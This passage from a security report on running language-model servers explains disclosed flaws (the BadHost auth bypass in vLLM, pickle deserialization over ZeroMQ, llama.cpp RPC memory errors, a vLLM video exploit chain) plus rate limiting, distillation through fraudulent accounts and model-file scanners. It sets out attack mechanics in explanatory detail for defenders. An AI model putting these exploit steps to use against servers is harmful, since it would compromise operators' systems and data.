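The example company could sensibly use all three. Its employees could sign in with their company accounts, LiteLLM and vLLM could authenticate each other with certificates, and the gateway would hold permanent keys for the outside providers that require them. Mutual TLS needs some care if there is a proxy between the caller and the application. The encrypted connection ends at the proxy, which then passes the caller's identity to the application, usually in a header. Callers who can also reach the application directly can forge that header.

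### BadHost: two readings of one address

BadHost, the Starlette flaw introduced earlier, let callers bypass key checks. The first line of a web request contains the path, such as `/foo`, and a separate line, the Host header, contains the name of the website, such as `example.com`. Starlette joined the two when a program needed the full address, but it did not check that the header contained a plausible name.

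OSV's *GHSA-86qp-5c8j-p5mr* (2026) gives an example in which the caller requests `/foo` but sends the Host header `example.com/abc?bar=`. The request then goes through these steps:

1. A security check in the middleware asks Starlette for the path of the request.
2. Starlette joins the header and the real path into `http://example.com/abc?bar=/foo`, and splits the result into its parts again.
3. A question mark ends the path of a web address, so Starlette reports the path as `/abc`. The real path has ended up among the parameters.
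4. The check applies the rule for `/abc`. If anyone may use that address, the request passes.
5. Starlette's router reads the real path from the first line and runs the function for `/foo`.

vLLM contained such a check. Its middleware demanded a key only if the rebuilt path began with `/v1`, the prefix of the functions that imitate OpenAI's interface, as the source lines in vLLM's advisory on Corgea show. If the rebuilt path began with anything else, the caller needed no key. OSV's *CVE-2026-48746* (2026) lists versions from 0.3.0 up to the fix in 0.22.0 as affected, which covers more than two years of releases.

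Servers behind nginx were safe from the bypass. On servers that strangers could reach directly, it may have added less risk than expected, because vLLM's operator guide warns that the `/invocations` endpoint runs the same model functions as the `/v1` endpoints and requires no key. Upgrading fixes the bypass but leaves `/invocations` open, so operators still cannot rely on the key alone to protect the model.

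#### Who found it, and how serious it was

The Alpha-Omega Project paid for the audit of vLLM that uncovered the flaw. OSTIF's founder, Derek, had offered vLLM a free review in a post on its forum, *Potential collaboration on a security audit of vLLM*. X41's auditor found the flaw on January 27, 2026 by reading code. A tool that compares installed packages with lists of known flaws would have missed it, because it was not yet listed. X41 then ran an automated search of other popular open-source projects and found several whose middleware had the same flaw.

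Another researcher, nic-lovin, reported the flaw to Starlette in February, at about the same time as X41. *Poisoning request.url.path in Starlette / FastAPI* also shows a second way to exploit it. If a program uses the rebuilt path to choose which file to open, a caller can make it read files outside the intended folder. Two independent discoveries within weeks suggest that attackers could have found the flaw too.

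Those involved disagreed about the flaw's severity, and their scores differ partly because they measure different things. The score of 6.5 in Starlette's own advisory is based on only limited harm to the program that uses the library. X41 D-Sec's *Request Host Header not Validated in Starlette* (2026) uses a newer version of the scoring system, which separates harm to the flawed component from harm to other systems. X41 rated the harm to Starlette as none and the harm to the systems behind it as high, which gives a score of 7, or "High". According to SecWest, the discoverers consider the flaw critical, which is stronger than the "High" in X41's advisory. CERT.UG, Uganda's national computer-emergency team, scores the effect on vLLM alone at 9.1.

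In *CVE-2026-48710: A Maintainer's Perspective* (2026), Starlette's maintainer, Marcelo Trylesinski, argues that the fault lies mainly with applications that decided permissions by path and ran without a proxy that checks the header. Starlette's router, he says, always ran the right function. He also objects to how the auditors handled the disclosure. Their first message gave unpaid volunteers about a month, and they later suggested publishing before a patch existed. SecWest, by contrast, complains that a patch proposed on March 1 did not come out until May 21, and then without a warning to the many projects that needed it.

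Trylesinski has a good case about where the mistake was made, but an operator deciding how fast to patch needs to know what an attacker can do, and the low score was a poor guide to that. InfoQ's *BadHost Vulnerability Exposes AI Agents, Evaluators, and LLM Gateways* (2026) puts Starlette's downloads at 325 million a week, so even an uncommon mistake among its users would affect many services. Microsoft concluded that the LiteLLM intruders probably got in through the exposed gateway, in a way consistent with BadHost combined with a LiteLLM flaw. On September 2, 2026, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, added BadHost to its list of flaws that attackers are known to have used, with a deadline of September 16 for fixing it, according to the record at GCVE (2026), a public database of flaws. The fix had already been available for more than three months.

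#### Attaching the check to the function

X41 advises developers to base authentication on the endpoint, the function that answers the request. In FastAPI, a developer can declare the key check as a requirement of that function. The check then runs after the router has chosen the function, so it doesn't rely on a second path that could differ from the one the router used. Developers who have to keep a path-based check can at least read the raw path, which is the value the router uses. Trylesinski would prefer that they drop path-based checks, since capital letters, a trailing slash or an encoded character can cause errors in path comparisons even without BadHost.

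Servers should also refuse requests without a key by default. vLLM's middleware required a key only for addresses with certain prefixes, so any new function outside those prefixes starts out open. vLLM's guide warns that this happens with functions added by plugins. The list of protected addresses is also hard to keep straight. The guide lists `/inference/v1/generate` as protected in one place and as bypassing the key in another.

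Refusing requests by default would not have been enough on its own to stop BadHost. X41's demonstration program refuses every address except its home page, but a caller can still get past it because the program checks the rebuilt path, which the caller can make look like the home page.

A failed authentication check should end the request, just as a request to an unknown address should be refused. When one of LiteLLM's login methods failed to validate a key, the gateway continued with an empty identity, and later checks let the request through, according to Forkast. Developers can test for both mistakes with a program that lists every function on the server, calls each one without a key, and reports any that responds but is not on a short list of public functions.

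Starlette 1.0.1 fixes BadHost by checking the header and falling back to the server's own address if the header is malformed. OSV's *GHSA-jp82-jpqv-5vv3* (2026) describes a less serious flaw that remained, in which the path could alter the website name in the rebuilt address. The developers fixed it in version 1.3.0. Operators can check for past BadHost attacks by searching old logs for Host headers that contain a slash, question mark or hash sign, which SecWest notes legitimate clients do not send.

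### Rationing requests and tokens

A caller with a valid key can still take more than a fair share of the service's capacity, by accident or on purpose. The usual remedy is the token bucket algorithm. Its tokens are units of permission, not the tokens that a language model processes, so we call them credits here. Each caller has a bucket that holds at most B credits and refills at r credits per second. A request removes credits, and if too few are left, the server refuses the request or makes it wait.

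The bucket contains at most B credits at the start of any period, and at most rt flow in during the next t seconds. The caller can't spend credits that were never there, so the most a caller can use in time t is

B + rt.

With a bucket size of B = 20 requests and a refill rate of r = 1 request per second, a caller can send 20 requests at once but no more than 80 in the first minute, and about 60 a minute after that. A simpler counter that allows 60 requests per calendar minute would let a caller send 120 in two seconds, with 60 in the last second of one minute and 60 in the first second of the next. The bucket also needs little storage, because the server keeps only the number of credits and the time of the last change, and calculates the refill when the next request arrives. If an operator runs several copies of the gateway, the copies must share these numbers, or a caller who spreads requests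 over four of them will get four times the allowance.

Counting requests is a poor way to limit the use of language models because requests vary so much in size. Sixty requests a minute come to 30,000 tokens if each request uses 500, but 6 million if each uses 100,000. A request limit low enough for the caller sending large requests would make the service useless to the caller sending small ones. Gateways therefore count tokens too, and often spending, because a token costs far more on some models than on others.

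Token limits are harder to enforce than request limits because the gateway can measure a request's input before forwarding it, but the length of the output is unknown until the model finishes. Suppose a caller with 10,000 credits left sends fifty requests at once, each with 2,000 tokens of input and permission for up to 4,000 tokens of output. If the gateway deducts credits only for finished answers, the balance is still 10,000 when it checks each request, so it admits all fifty, which could use 300,000 tokens.

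The solution is to reserve the most credits a request could use, then refund those it doesn't use. The gateway deducts 6,000 credits for the first request, which leaves 4,000, so it refuses the other forty-nine. If the answer is only 500 tokens long, the gateway returns 3,500 credits. It should also refund unused credits when a request fails or the caller disconnects, or honest users will slowly lose their allowance to requests that produced nothing. But it should still deduct credits for whatever the model wrote before a disconnection, since otherwise callers could read most of an answer without using any. Reserving credits penalises callers who always ask for the highest possible maximum, but they can avoid this by setting a realistic one.

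The reservation must also account for the parameter that requests several answers to one prompt. vLLM accepts up to 16,384 answers per request by default. At 1,000 tokens per answer, one request could produce about 16 million tokens. vLLM's guide suggests a limit of 64 or 128 for public-facing services.

### Why length and simultaneous requests need their own limits

A limit per minute controls how much work a caller causes, but not how much memory the caller occupies at one moment. Most of that memory is the KV cache, which grows with every token of a request. For each token, every layer of the model stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values (no relation to API keys). Many models divide these among several "heads", which are parts of a layer that work side by side. The memory per token is

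2 × layers × KV heads × head size × bytes per number.

A model with 80 layers, 8 KV heads, a head size of 128 and 2 bytes per number needs 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 328 kB, of key-value cache for each token. A request of 100,000 tokens therefore takes up about 33 GB, or about 40% of the memory of an 80 GB H100.

The example company's model is larger. Llama 3.1 405B, which is the same size, has 126 layers but otherwise the same dimensions as the smaller model, so it needs about 516 kB of cache per token. The company's sixteen GPUs have 1,280 GB of memory in total. If vLLM may use 90% of that, about 342 GB remain after the 810 GB of weights, less a little for other working memory. That is enough for roughly 1,300 requests of 500 tokens, but only six of 100,000. Requests that begin with the same text can share part of the cache, and some newer models store less per token,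 but memory use still grows with the length of the text.

One caller could therefore fill the cache with a handful of long requests while staying within a generous per-minute limit. Other callers would have to wait, or the engine might discard some of their intermediate results and recompute them later. Limiting both the length of each request and the number of requests a caller may have in progress prevents this. The most memory one caller can hold is determined by the product of these two limits. If the company allows each caller two simultaneous requests of 16,000 tokens, each caller can hold about 16.5 GB, and twenty callers can use their full allowance at once. The length limit belongs in vLLM, which has a setting for it, while the gateway is the better place to count each caller's simultaneous requests because it identifies the callers.

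### Files that grow when the server opens them

Callers can also send audio and images, and the size of these files does not reliably indicate how much memory they will need. In June 2026, OSV's *CVE-2026-54233* (2026) disclosed a flaw in vLLM's speech-to-text function. vLLM refused uploads of more than 25 MB, but a 25 MB Opus-compressed file could expand to about 14.9 GB, roughly 600 times its size. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3404* (2026) explains that vLLM checked the size of the compressed file but not the decoded audio.

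The audio expands to 14.9 GB because Opus needs very little space for silence or simple sounds, while the decoder writes every sample as a four-byte number. At 48,000 samples per second, that is about 21 and a half hours of sound. According to vLLM's advisory, as Corgea reproduces it, a few simultaneous uploads, each within the documented limit, are enough to exhaust a server's memory, so a limit on requests per minute would not have helped much.

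The developers fixed the flaw in vLLM 0.23.1rc0, which limits decoded audio to ten minutes and, separately, to 256 MiB. The size limit is needed because vLLM calculates the duration from the sampling rate in the file's header, and an attacker can put a false rate there to make a long recording look short. Relying on the header is a mistake similar to the one in Bleeding Llama, where Ollama accepted the dimensions in a model file without checking them.

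The same problem exists for embeddings, lists of numbers that a caller can send in place of text. A few hundred bytes can describe a table that would fill hundreds of gigabytes, nearly all of it zeros. vLLM now compares the described size with a limit before it reserves any memory. The check has to come first to protect memory. In versions 0.22.0 to 0.23.0, vLLM checked the size of audio uploads only after reading the whole file into memory, as OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2305* (2026) records. A proxy that rejects large uploads before they reach vLLM protects against this kind of mistake, but not against a small file that expands when decoded, because the proxy doesn't decode files.

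### What limits on one account cannot stop

Every limit so far applies to one key or one account, so it works only if accounts are hard to get. A person with N accounts has a total limit of N × (B + rt) instead of B + rt. Spreading requests across accounts is most useful to someone who wants to copy a model through its API. They can do this without the weights by sending the model many questions, saving the answers and training another model on them, a technique called distillation.

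In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which many ordinary customers exceed. At 60 requests a minute, one account would need about 185 days to make 16 million requests, while 24,000 accounts each sending at that rate would need about 11 minutes. Per-account limits can't offset that difference without becoming too strict for paying customers. In the same month, Google described a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make its Gemini models reveal their reasoning.

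Outsiders can't verify Anthropic's claims about who was responsible because the evidence is in its own records, and Anthropic competes with the companies it names. The conclusion about rate limits does not depend on who was behind the accounts.

Providers can respond by applying limits to groups of accounts. If two hundred accounts share a payment card or a network, or send nearly identical questions at regular intervals, the provider can give them a single shared rate limit. It can also start new accounts with small allowances and require proof of identity before raising them. Leaving the model's detailed reasoning out of its answers makes those answers less useful for training. These measures inconvenience honest customers, and the copiers adapt. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated requests from other customers, which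 made the pattern harder to detect.

The example company's task is easier while an administrator creates every account by hand, because an outsider would have to steal keys one at a time. If the company trains the model on its own documents and then opens the service to public sign-up, the model will be worth copying, and the company will have no simple way to tell a thousand new customers from one person with a thousand accounts.

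## Disclosed flaws in inference engines

API keys and rate limits control who may send requests to an engine and how many. They don't help if one permitted request can take over the server, or if an attacker can bypass the API. Since 2024, researchers have published advisories on both problems. Some of the flaws are in the sockets that an engine opens for internal traffic, which often require no key. Others are in the code that decodes what callers send.

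An advisory explains one failure in detail, often with the lines of code at fault, so the mechanism is usually clear even when the number of affected servers is uncertain.

### Python objects sent between processes

Many engines connect their processes with ZeroMQ, a library that passes messages directly between programs. ZeroMQ delivers bytes and leaves the programs to interpret them. It can authenticate and encrypt connections, but only if developers set this up.

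Python's version of the library has two functions for exchanging whole objects. One turns an object into a pickle and sends it. The other, `recv_pyobj()`, receives a message and rebuilds the object with Python's pickle module. Since a pickle can make Python call any function it names, anyone who can send a message to the socket can run commands on the machine that reads it. The attacker doesn't need an API key or any knowledge of the model.

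Oligo Security, which sells software that monitors running programs, found this combination in 2024 in Meta's Llama Stack, a toolkit for building applications on language models. Meta replaced pickle with JSON that October (CVE-2024-50050). Oligo then found nearly identical code in vLLM, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, SGLang and Modular's Max Server, and also lists Microsoft's research engine Sarathi-Serve as vulnerable. It published the findings under the name ShadowMQ in November 2025.

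Developers had copied some of this code between projects, in places line for line. SGLang's vulnerable file begins with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", and Max Server borrowed from both. This is good evidence of copying among those three projects, but weaker evidence that all the vulnerable code came from Meta's, where Oligo first noticed the pattern. `recv_pyobj()` is about the easiest way to receive a Python object through ZeroMQ, so some teams may have chosen it independently.

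Later fixes to the original code don't reach copies of it, so each project needed its own patch. NVIDIA added an HMAC, a value the sender computes from the message and a secret key. The receiver recomputes it with the same key and discards the message if the two values differ. This blocks senders who don't have the key, as long as the receiver checks the HMAC before unpickling the message. But an intruder who controls one worker also has the key and can sign malicious messages to the others.

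Modular replaced pickle with MessagePack, a format for plain data such as numbers, text and lists. An intruder on one worker can still send false data to another, but can't name a function for the recipient to call. This repair usually takes more work, because developers have to define what each message may contain.

vLLM's developers did neither. Oligo describes the vLLM flaw, CVE-2025-30165, as fixed because a newer engine had replaced the vulnerable one as the default. The developers' own advisory, reproduced in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* (2026), puts it differently: "we have decided not to fix this issue". The old engine had been off by default since version 0.8.0, they explained, and a repair would have been fairly invasive. The same OSV record nevertheless gives 0.10.0 as the fixed version. An operator who had turned the old engine back on could therefore read that the flaw was fixed,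 that nobody would fix it, or that an upgrade would fix it.

A firewall that blocked incoming connections to the vulnerable machines would not have protected them from this flaw, because they opened the connection themselves. They were the secondary servers of a multi-server installation, which connected to the primary server and unpickled whatever it sent. An intruder who controlled the primary, or who could redirect traffic on the local network, could take over all the secondary servers.

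Similar flaws continued to appear after Oligo publicised the pattern. Aqua Security's *CVE-2026-26220* (2026) describes LightLLM, an engine that read pickles from WebSocket connections rather than ZeroMQ. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of flaws, warned in March 2026 about pickle over ZeroMQ in SGLang. OSV's *CVE-2026-26210* (2026) covers KTransformers, whose socket accepted connections on every network interface. In July, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14890* (2026) recorded another case in SGLang.

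VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* reports that LMDeploy checked the type of the object it received only after pickle had rebuilt it, when an attacker's command would already have run.

Several of these newer flaws are in features that divide the work in new ways. LightLLM and LMDeploy, for example, can have one group of machines process prompts and another generate the answers, so the groups have to coordinate over a network. Each such feature adds a socket, and its developers have to decide again how to read the data it receives.

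### LMCache and llama.cpp's remote server

LMCache is an add-on that stores KV caches so that engines such as vLLM can reuse them. In its multiprocess mode, it runs as a separate server that several workers share. On October 7, 2026, the security company JFrog disclosed that an attacker could run commands on this server by sending it one message, without logging in. The flaw, CVE-2026-105192, has a severity score of 9.8. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) traces it to a message type that LMCache unpickled while still reading the message's arguments, before it checked what kind of message had arrived.

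By default, the server accepted connections only from its own machine, and a copy of LMCache running inside a single vLLM process opened no port. But the project's example for Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines, configured the server to listen on every network interface. The official container images also ran LMCache as root, the account with full administrative rights, so an operator who followed the project's examples could end up with the most dangerous configuration.

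There was no fix on the day of disclosure. OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026) lists a fix nine days later, in version 0.5.6, and gives the affected versions as 0.3.9 onwards. The developers replaced pickle with MessagePack and a list of permitted types. They also made the example configurations listen only on the local machine and stopped running the containers as root. The new version changes the message format, so operators probably have to upgrade the cache server and its workers together.

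The RPC server in llama.cpp lets one computer use the processors of others, so that a group of small machines can run a model too large for any one of them. (A remote procedure call, or RPC, is a request for another machine to carry out an operation.) The server doesn't use pickle, and its flaws are memory errors like those in the programs that read GGUF files.

The latest flaw is CVE-2026-137567 in llama.cpp, which researcher Min P. Hong found. A client can ask the server to copy one tensor onto another, and the server should first check that the destination lies inside the memory reserved for it. According to *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (Faisal, 2026), the server skipped this check if the destination tensor had no elements, but still made the copy. A client can also ask for the locations of the server's buffers. By combining this information with the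 missing check, an attacker could write to a memory address of their choice, and so crash the server or run code on it.

ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) lists the affected builds as b11450 and later, before b12658, which contains the fix. The developers released b12658 on November 24, two days before the disclosure. Nobody had reported an attack by the end of the month. The severity score is 9.3 or 9.8, depending on the version of the scoring system.

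NVD's *CVE-2026-34159 Detail* describes a similar, earlier flaw in the same server, which skipped all its bounds checks when one field of a tensor was zero. Build b8492 fixed the flaw. In both cases, a zero that a programmer might take for a harmless special case turned off the protection. Lutra Security's *llama.cpp Use-After-Free in RPC GRAPH_RECOMPUTE Handler* (2026) describes another flaw, which let an attacker make the server repeat a stored calculation after it had released the memory involved.

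The table gives the status of each internal channel.

| Software | What read the attacker's message | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack | Pickle over ZeroMQ | Fixed in October 2024, with JSON |
| TensorRT-LLM | Pickle over ZeroMQ | Fixed in May 2025, with an HMAC |
| Max Server | Pickle over ZeroMQ | Fixed in June 2025, with MessagePack |
| vLLM's old engine | Pickle over ZeroMQ | Developers declined to fix it; the newer engine is unaffected |
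| Sarathi-Serve | Pickle over ZeroMQ | Unfixed in November 2025 |
| SGLang | Pickle over ZeroMQ | Incomplete fixes in November 2025; further flaws in March and July 2026 |
| LightLLM | Pickle over WebSocket | Versions up to 1.1.0 affected |
| KTransformers | Pickle over ZeroMQ | Versions up to 0.5.3 affected |
| LMDeploy | Pickle over ZeroMQ | Fixed in 0.16.0 |
| LMCache | Pickle over ZeroMQ | Fixed in 0.5.6 |
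| llama.cpp's RPC server | Its own format, with faulty memory checks | CVE-2026-137567 fixed in b12658 |

### A video that could take over vLLM

Most callers cannot reach internal sockets, but anyone who could send a request to a model that accepts video could exploit CVE-2026-22778, which vLLM's developers disclosed in February 2026. The vulnerability combined two flaws, neither of which was enough on its own for a reliable attack.

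The first flaw exposed a memory address in an error message. If a caller sent a damaged image, the Python library that opens images reported that it could not identify the file, and its message included the address of the object holding the data. vLLM passed the message to the caller unchanged.

Operating systems place a program's memory at random addresses each time it starts, so that attackers don't know where to find the functions they want to misuse. According to NVD, the leaked address reduced the possibilities from 4 billion to about eight. If each wrong guess crashed the server and restarting took a minute, an attacker would need about eight minutes on average with the leak, compared with more than 7,000 years without it.

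OX Security's *Millions of AI Servers at Risk* traces the second flaw to a video decoder for JPEG2000, an image format that can also store video frames. vLLM reads videos with OpenCV, a library that includes the decoder. The decoder keeps a frame's brightness in one area of memory and its colours in two others, which are often smaller because people notice less detail in colour. For a frame of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, brightness might take 1,000,000 bytes and each colour channel 250,000.

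A field in the file assigns the channels, and the decoder followed it without comparing sizes. An attacker could direct the brightness data into one of the colour areas, and in this example the last 750,000 bytes would spill into neighbouring memory. That memory may include the address of a function the program will call. The attacker can use the leak to work out roughly where to find a function that runs commands. If the attacker replaces the stored address with that function's address, the program calls that function instead.

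GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) lists vLLM versions from 0.8.3 up to the fix in 0.14.1 as affected, with a severity score of 9.8. An API key did not prevent the attack, because the attacker could use the unprotected `/invocations` endpoint. OX Security's title is too strong, because the three million-plus monthly downloads the company cites are not a count of servers, and servers without a video model were safe. The flaw did not affect the company in the earlier example, because its model reads only text.

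#### The routes that the fix missed

vLLM's developers repaired both halves. They updated OpenCV, and they wrote a function that removes memory addresses from error messages. They added this function at four places in the part of the server that imitates OpenAI's interface.

In a later report, reproduced in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3408* (2026), the researcher Kai Aizen lists five other places that still sent the raw message. Most of this code was newer than the fix. The developers introduced the cleaning function on January 9, 2026, and six days later added a second interface, imitating Anthropic's, that did not use it. They also left the function out of a token-counting endpoint in March and code for live speech recognition in May.

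vLLM did have a general error handler that cleaned messages, but it ran only for errors that no other code had caught. The newer endpoints caught their own errors and wrote their own replies, so the general handler never saw them. Aizen therefore suggested cleaning every error reply at the point where it leaves the server. Developers could then add endpoints without having to remember the rule.

The remaining leak has a much lower score, 5.3, which seems right because an address alone doesn't let anyone run code, and the known decoder flaw was gone. The leak would become useful to an attacker again if somebody found another memory error. OSV's *CVE-2026-54236* (2026) lists 0.23.1rc0 as the first version with the complete fix.

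#### Embeddings that point outside their own table

CVE-2025-62164 is a flaw in how vLLM handles prompt embeddings, which callers can send in place of text. Callers can send these as a sparse tensor, which saves space by storing only the nonzero values and their positions. vLLM expanded the tensor into an ordinary table and wrote each value at the position given. If a caller described a table with ten rows and then gave a value for row 5,000, vLLM would write outside the table.

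PyTorch can check for such positions, but OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2018* explains that since version 2.8.0 it has done so only if a program enables the check, which vLLM did not do. The new default removed a check that vLLM's developers had relied on, perhaps without knowing it. They had used the restricted loader, `weights_only=True`, as PyTorch recommends. That loader blocks forbidden functions, but this attack needed none. An attacker could crash vLLM 0.10.2 and 0.11.0 and possibly execute code remotely. Version 0.11.1 fixed the flaw.

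Before version 0.30.0, released in September 2026, one malformed value in a request could crash vLLM if it used LMCache's multiprocess server, The Hacker News reports. The attacker could not run code, but a service with only one copy of its model would go down each time someone sent the request.

### The dispute over trusted networks

Maintainers have several times answered reports about internal channels by saying that operators are responsible for keeping those channels on a private network. Critics reply that software should be safe by default. Ray is the longest-running case of this dispute.

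Ray is a framework for running Python programs across many machines, and vLLM can use it to manage several servers. In 2023 security researchers reported that Ray's interface for submitting jobs required no authentication, so anyone who could reach it could run code on the cluster. The issue is listed as CVE-2023-48022, but Anyscale, the company behind Ray, disputed that it was a flaw. The CVE entry records Anyscale's position that Ray is not intended for use outside a "strictly controlled network environment".

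Many operators ran Ray outside such an environment anyway. In the campaign that Oligo Security calls ShadowRay, attackers used the GPUs in Ray clusters to mine cryptocurrency. Some scanning tools leave out disputed CVEs, so they did not warn operators about this one. In late 2025 Ray's developers added optional token authentication, which was off by default.

vLLM's documentation takes a similar line about the traffic between servers, which operators must protect by "placing the nodes on an isolated network". The warning from llama.cpp is blunter. It describes the RPC server as "fragile and insecure" and continues: "Never run the RPC server on an open network". The project's security policy repeats the advice for untrusted networks and does not treat problems of this kind as vulnerabilities. In January 2026 llama.cpp's maintainers merged a change to the policy with the title "narrow down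 the scope of what we consider a vulnerability".

There is a reasonable case for shipping Ray and llama.cpp's RPC server without authentication. Ray is meant to run the programs people submit, just as a remote-login tool is meant to give access to a computer, so that ability is arguably not a flaw. Most people who run llama.cpp at home never start the RPC server, and the project warns users of the risk. Authentication also adds work, because someone has to create keys, distribute them to every machine and replace them when they leak.

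But at least one group of operators followed the advice and was still not safe. vLLM let operators set a private address for one of its cache-transfer features. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567* (2026) explains that PyTorch, which opened the socket, used this address only for outgoing connections and listened on every network. An operator who had entered a private address could therefore still be exposed to the internet, and the feature unpickled whatever it received. PyTorch's developers said the behaviour was intentional, and vLLM's developers worked around it in version 0.8.5.

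Listening only on the local machine by default also gives only partial protection. LMCache and llama.cpp's RPC server both do this, but people start these servers mainly so that other machines can connect. Once operators allow those connections, only the network protects them. Faisal points out that internal networks are often broader than their operators realise, and an intruder who has broken into any machine on such a network can reach the port.

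More than a year before the flaw of November 2026, Rohlf (2025) objected in *Root Cause* that llama.cpp's RPC server "lacks authentication, sandboxing and other basic security controls". He considered the code that reads messages "mostly sane" and expected to find more trouble deeper in the program. The later disclosures support his objection to the design but not his confidence in this code, since CVE-2026-34159 was in a function that reads tensors from messages. He also noticed that none of the project's automated tests for hostile input covered the RPC server.

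Calling a flaw out of scope can also affect whether anyone fixes it. The maintainers fixed the memory errors described above, but Intruder's *CVE-2026-78147* (2026) concerns a report that the earlier fix had left other tensor fields unchecked. GitHub closed that report automatically because nobody had responded. It closed the report behind Debian's *CVE-2026-86317* the same way, and Debian lists its own llama.cpp packages as vulnerable.

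On balance, the critics are right about pickle. Meta, Modular and LMCache all replaced it, LMCache within nine days of the public disclosure, and operators lose nothing when cache messages can no longer run commands. The maintainers' argument is stronger for Ray, where a different message format would not help because Ray is designed to run submitted code. Authentication does help, and Ray eventually added it.

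### What a count of advisories measures

The number of CVEs recorded for an inference engine depends heavily on who has examined it. Ten of llama.cpp's CVEs came from a single audit by Tokarev and Itach. The flaw that Oligo found in Sarathi-Serve had no CVE number, so a tool that searches for CVEs would not report it.

People also disagree about which bugs count as vulnerabilities. llama.cpp's later policy excludes bugs that only make its web server hang or crash. VulnCheck, which can issue CVE numbers, nevertheless published one in November 2026 for a flaw that let callers exhaust that server's memory. A project with a strict definition will have a lower total than one with a broad definition, even if their code is equally good.

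Dates and version ranges can also be misleading. According to Lutra Security's record, VulnCheck reserved the CVE number for the stored-calculation flaw in April 2026 but published it in August, so the flaw seems four months newer than it is. The record for vLLM's incomplete fix lists every release since 0.0.1 as affected, although the faulty code dates from 2026.

Advisories rarely show how many servers are exposed or whether anyone has attacked them. JFrog gave operators no way to tell whether an intruder had already used the LMCache flaw. Oligo searched the internet and found thousands of reachable ZeroMQ sockets, some of which it says clearly belonged to inference servers. But it identified the sockets by how ZeroMQ opens a connection, which doesn't show whether the program uses pickle, and many other kinds of software also use ZeroMQ.

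### Containing an engine that an attacker has taken over

New flaws keep appearing in these engines, so operators should plan for an attacker who gets code running on one. They should first keep internal sockets on a private interface, a network connection that the internet can't reach. After the experience with PyTorch, entering the right address in the settings isn't enough. Operators should also list the sockets that are actually open on each server and try to connect to them from outside. A firewall can then restrict each port to the machines that need it. Processes on the same machine can often use a local socket instead, which other machines can't reach and ordinary file permissions protect.

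The example company could connect its two servers through an encrypted tunnel that accepts only machines with the right key. The tunnel would authenticate all traffic between them, which the engine does not do, and keep out everyone else in the hosting firm's network. It would not protect either server from the other, so the company should treat a break-in on one as a break-in on both.

An inference engine rarely needs root to serve a model. A container limits what a program can see, but it shares the host's operating-system kernel, and root inside a container has more ways to break out than an ordinary user does, especially if the operator has given the container extra privileges or access to the host's directories. Running the engine as an ordinary user also stops an intruder from altering the engine's own files, provided that user does not own them.

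An ordinary user can still read everything the engine can, including the prompts passing through it, so the company shouldn't keep its OpenAI key on the same machine. It can make the directory with the weights read-only so that an intruder can't replace the model. It can also block outgoing connections except to the other server and the gateway, which makes it harder for the intruder to download tools or send data out. Services that let callers submit videos could also decode them in a separate process without network access, where a flaw in the decoder would give the attacker very little.

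Operators can also switch off features they don't use. vLLM can refuse video even if the model accepts it, and OX Security recommends that operators who can't install the fix disable video models. An operator whose callers send only text has no reason to accept prompt embeddings. Faisal notes that CVE-2026-137567 does not affect anyone who has never started llama.cpp's RPC server.

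## Laboratory tests of model scanners and safer loaders

Pickle is harder to give up than video input because some popular models come only in that format. For people who must load these models, researchers have developed scanners, which inspect a file before anyone opens it, and restricted loaders, which limit what the file can do. Restricted loaders have mostly outperformed scanners in laboratory tests, but the scores depend heavily on which files the researchers chose.

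### How common pickle still is

Over about two years, Kellas and colleagues took ten measurements of the Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In the last one, in March 2025, 44.9% of 16,661 repositories contained a pickle file, and downloads of such repositories were still rising. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) used nearly the same threshold in *DITTO* but found pickle in only 929 of 10,023 repositories (9.3%).

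Both figures can be right, because the first covers popular repositories of any age and the second covers only those created between July 2025 and June 2026. Models stay popular for years. If half of 10,000 older repositories and 9% of 10,000 newer ones contained pickle, the overall share would be about 30%, even though few new publishers were choosing the format. The methods also differ. Kellas and colleagues identified formats by file extension, while Qin and colleagues checked 1,266 doubtful files and found that 580 did not need pickle.

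Neither figure measures how often people load a pickle file. Repositories that contain pickle had about 2.1 billion downloads a month in early 2025, but some 1.7 billion of these were from repositories that also offered safetensors. The other 400 million or so were from repositories that offered only pickle.

New models still use pickle partly because PyTorch's ordinary saving function produces it. Some libraries also save whole Python objects, which safetensors cannot store. Kellas and colleagues noticed that developers who adapt a large language model often publish the result with an extra pickle file that records their training settings, even if the original model came as safetensors. Qin and colleagues found pickle files from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, among others, and the most popular file they found had 7.2 million downloads a month.

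### How scanners work

Most scanners find the pickle inside a model file and compare the functions it imports with a fixed list. ModelScan, from the security company Protect AI, mainly uses a list of forbidden functions. Fickling, from the security firm Trail of Bits, uses a list of permitted ones. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, uses both kinds of list and leaves users to judge any function on neither.

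ModelTracer, by contrast, loads the model and records the program's requests to the operating system, such as starting another program or opening a network connection. Because this runs any attack the model contains, it is only safe on an isolated machine. ModelTracer also relies on a list of suspicious requests. In a test by Kellas and colleagues, it missed 40 of 84 malicious files because the list did not include reading and writing files.

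A more basic problem with lists is that the same function can be harmless in one model and dangerous in another. Python's `getattr` fetches a named part of an object. Image-recognition models from the company Ultralytics use it to rebuild themselves, but an attacker can use it to reach a function that runs commands. Qin and colleagues inspected 21 files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" and found nothing malicious, although ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling flagged all 21. Most of the files were adapted Ultralytics models that used `getattr`.

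Their own scanner, DITTO, looks at how a model uses each function:

1. It starts the framework's normal loading function, so that it finds the same pickle that the framework would.
2. It follows the instructions in an imitation of the pickle machine. When an instruction would import or call something outside PyTorch's list of permitted functions, DITTO records a placeholder and does not run it.
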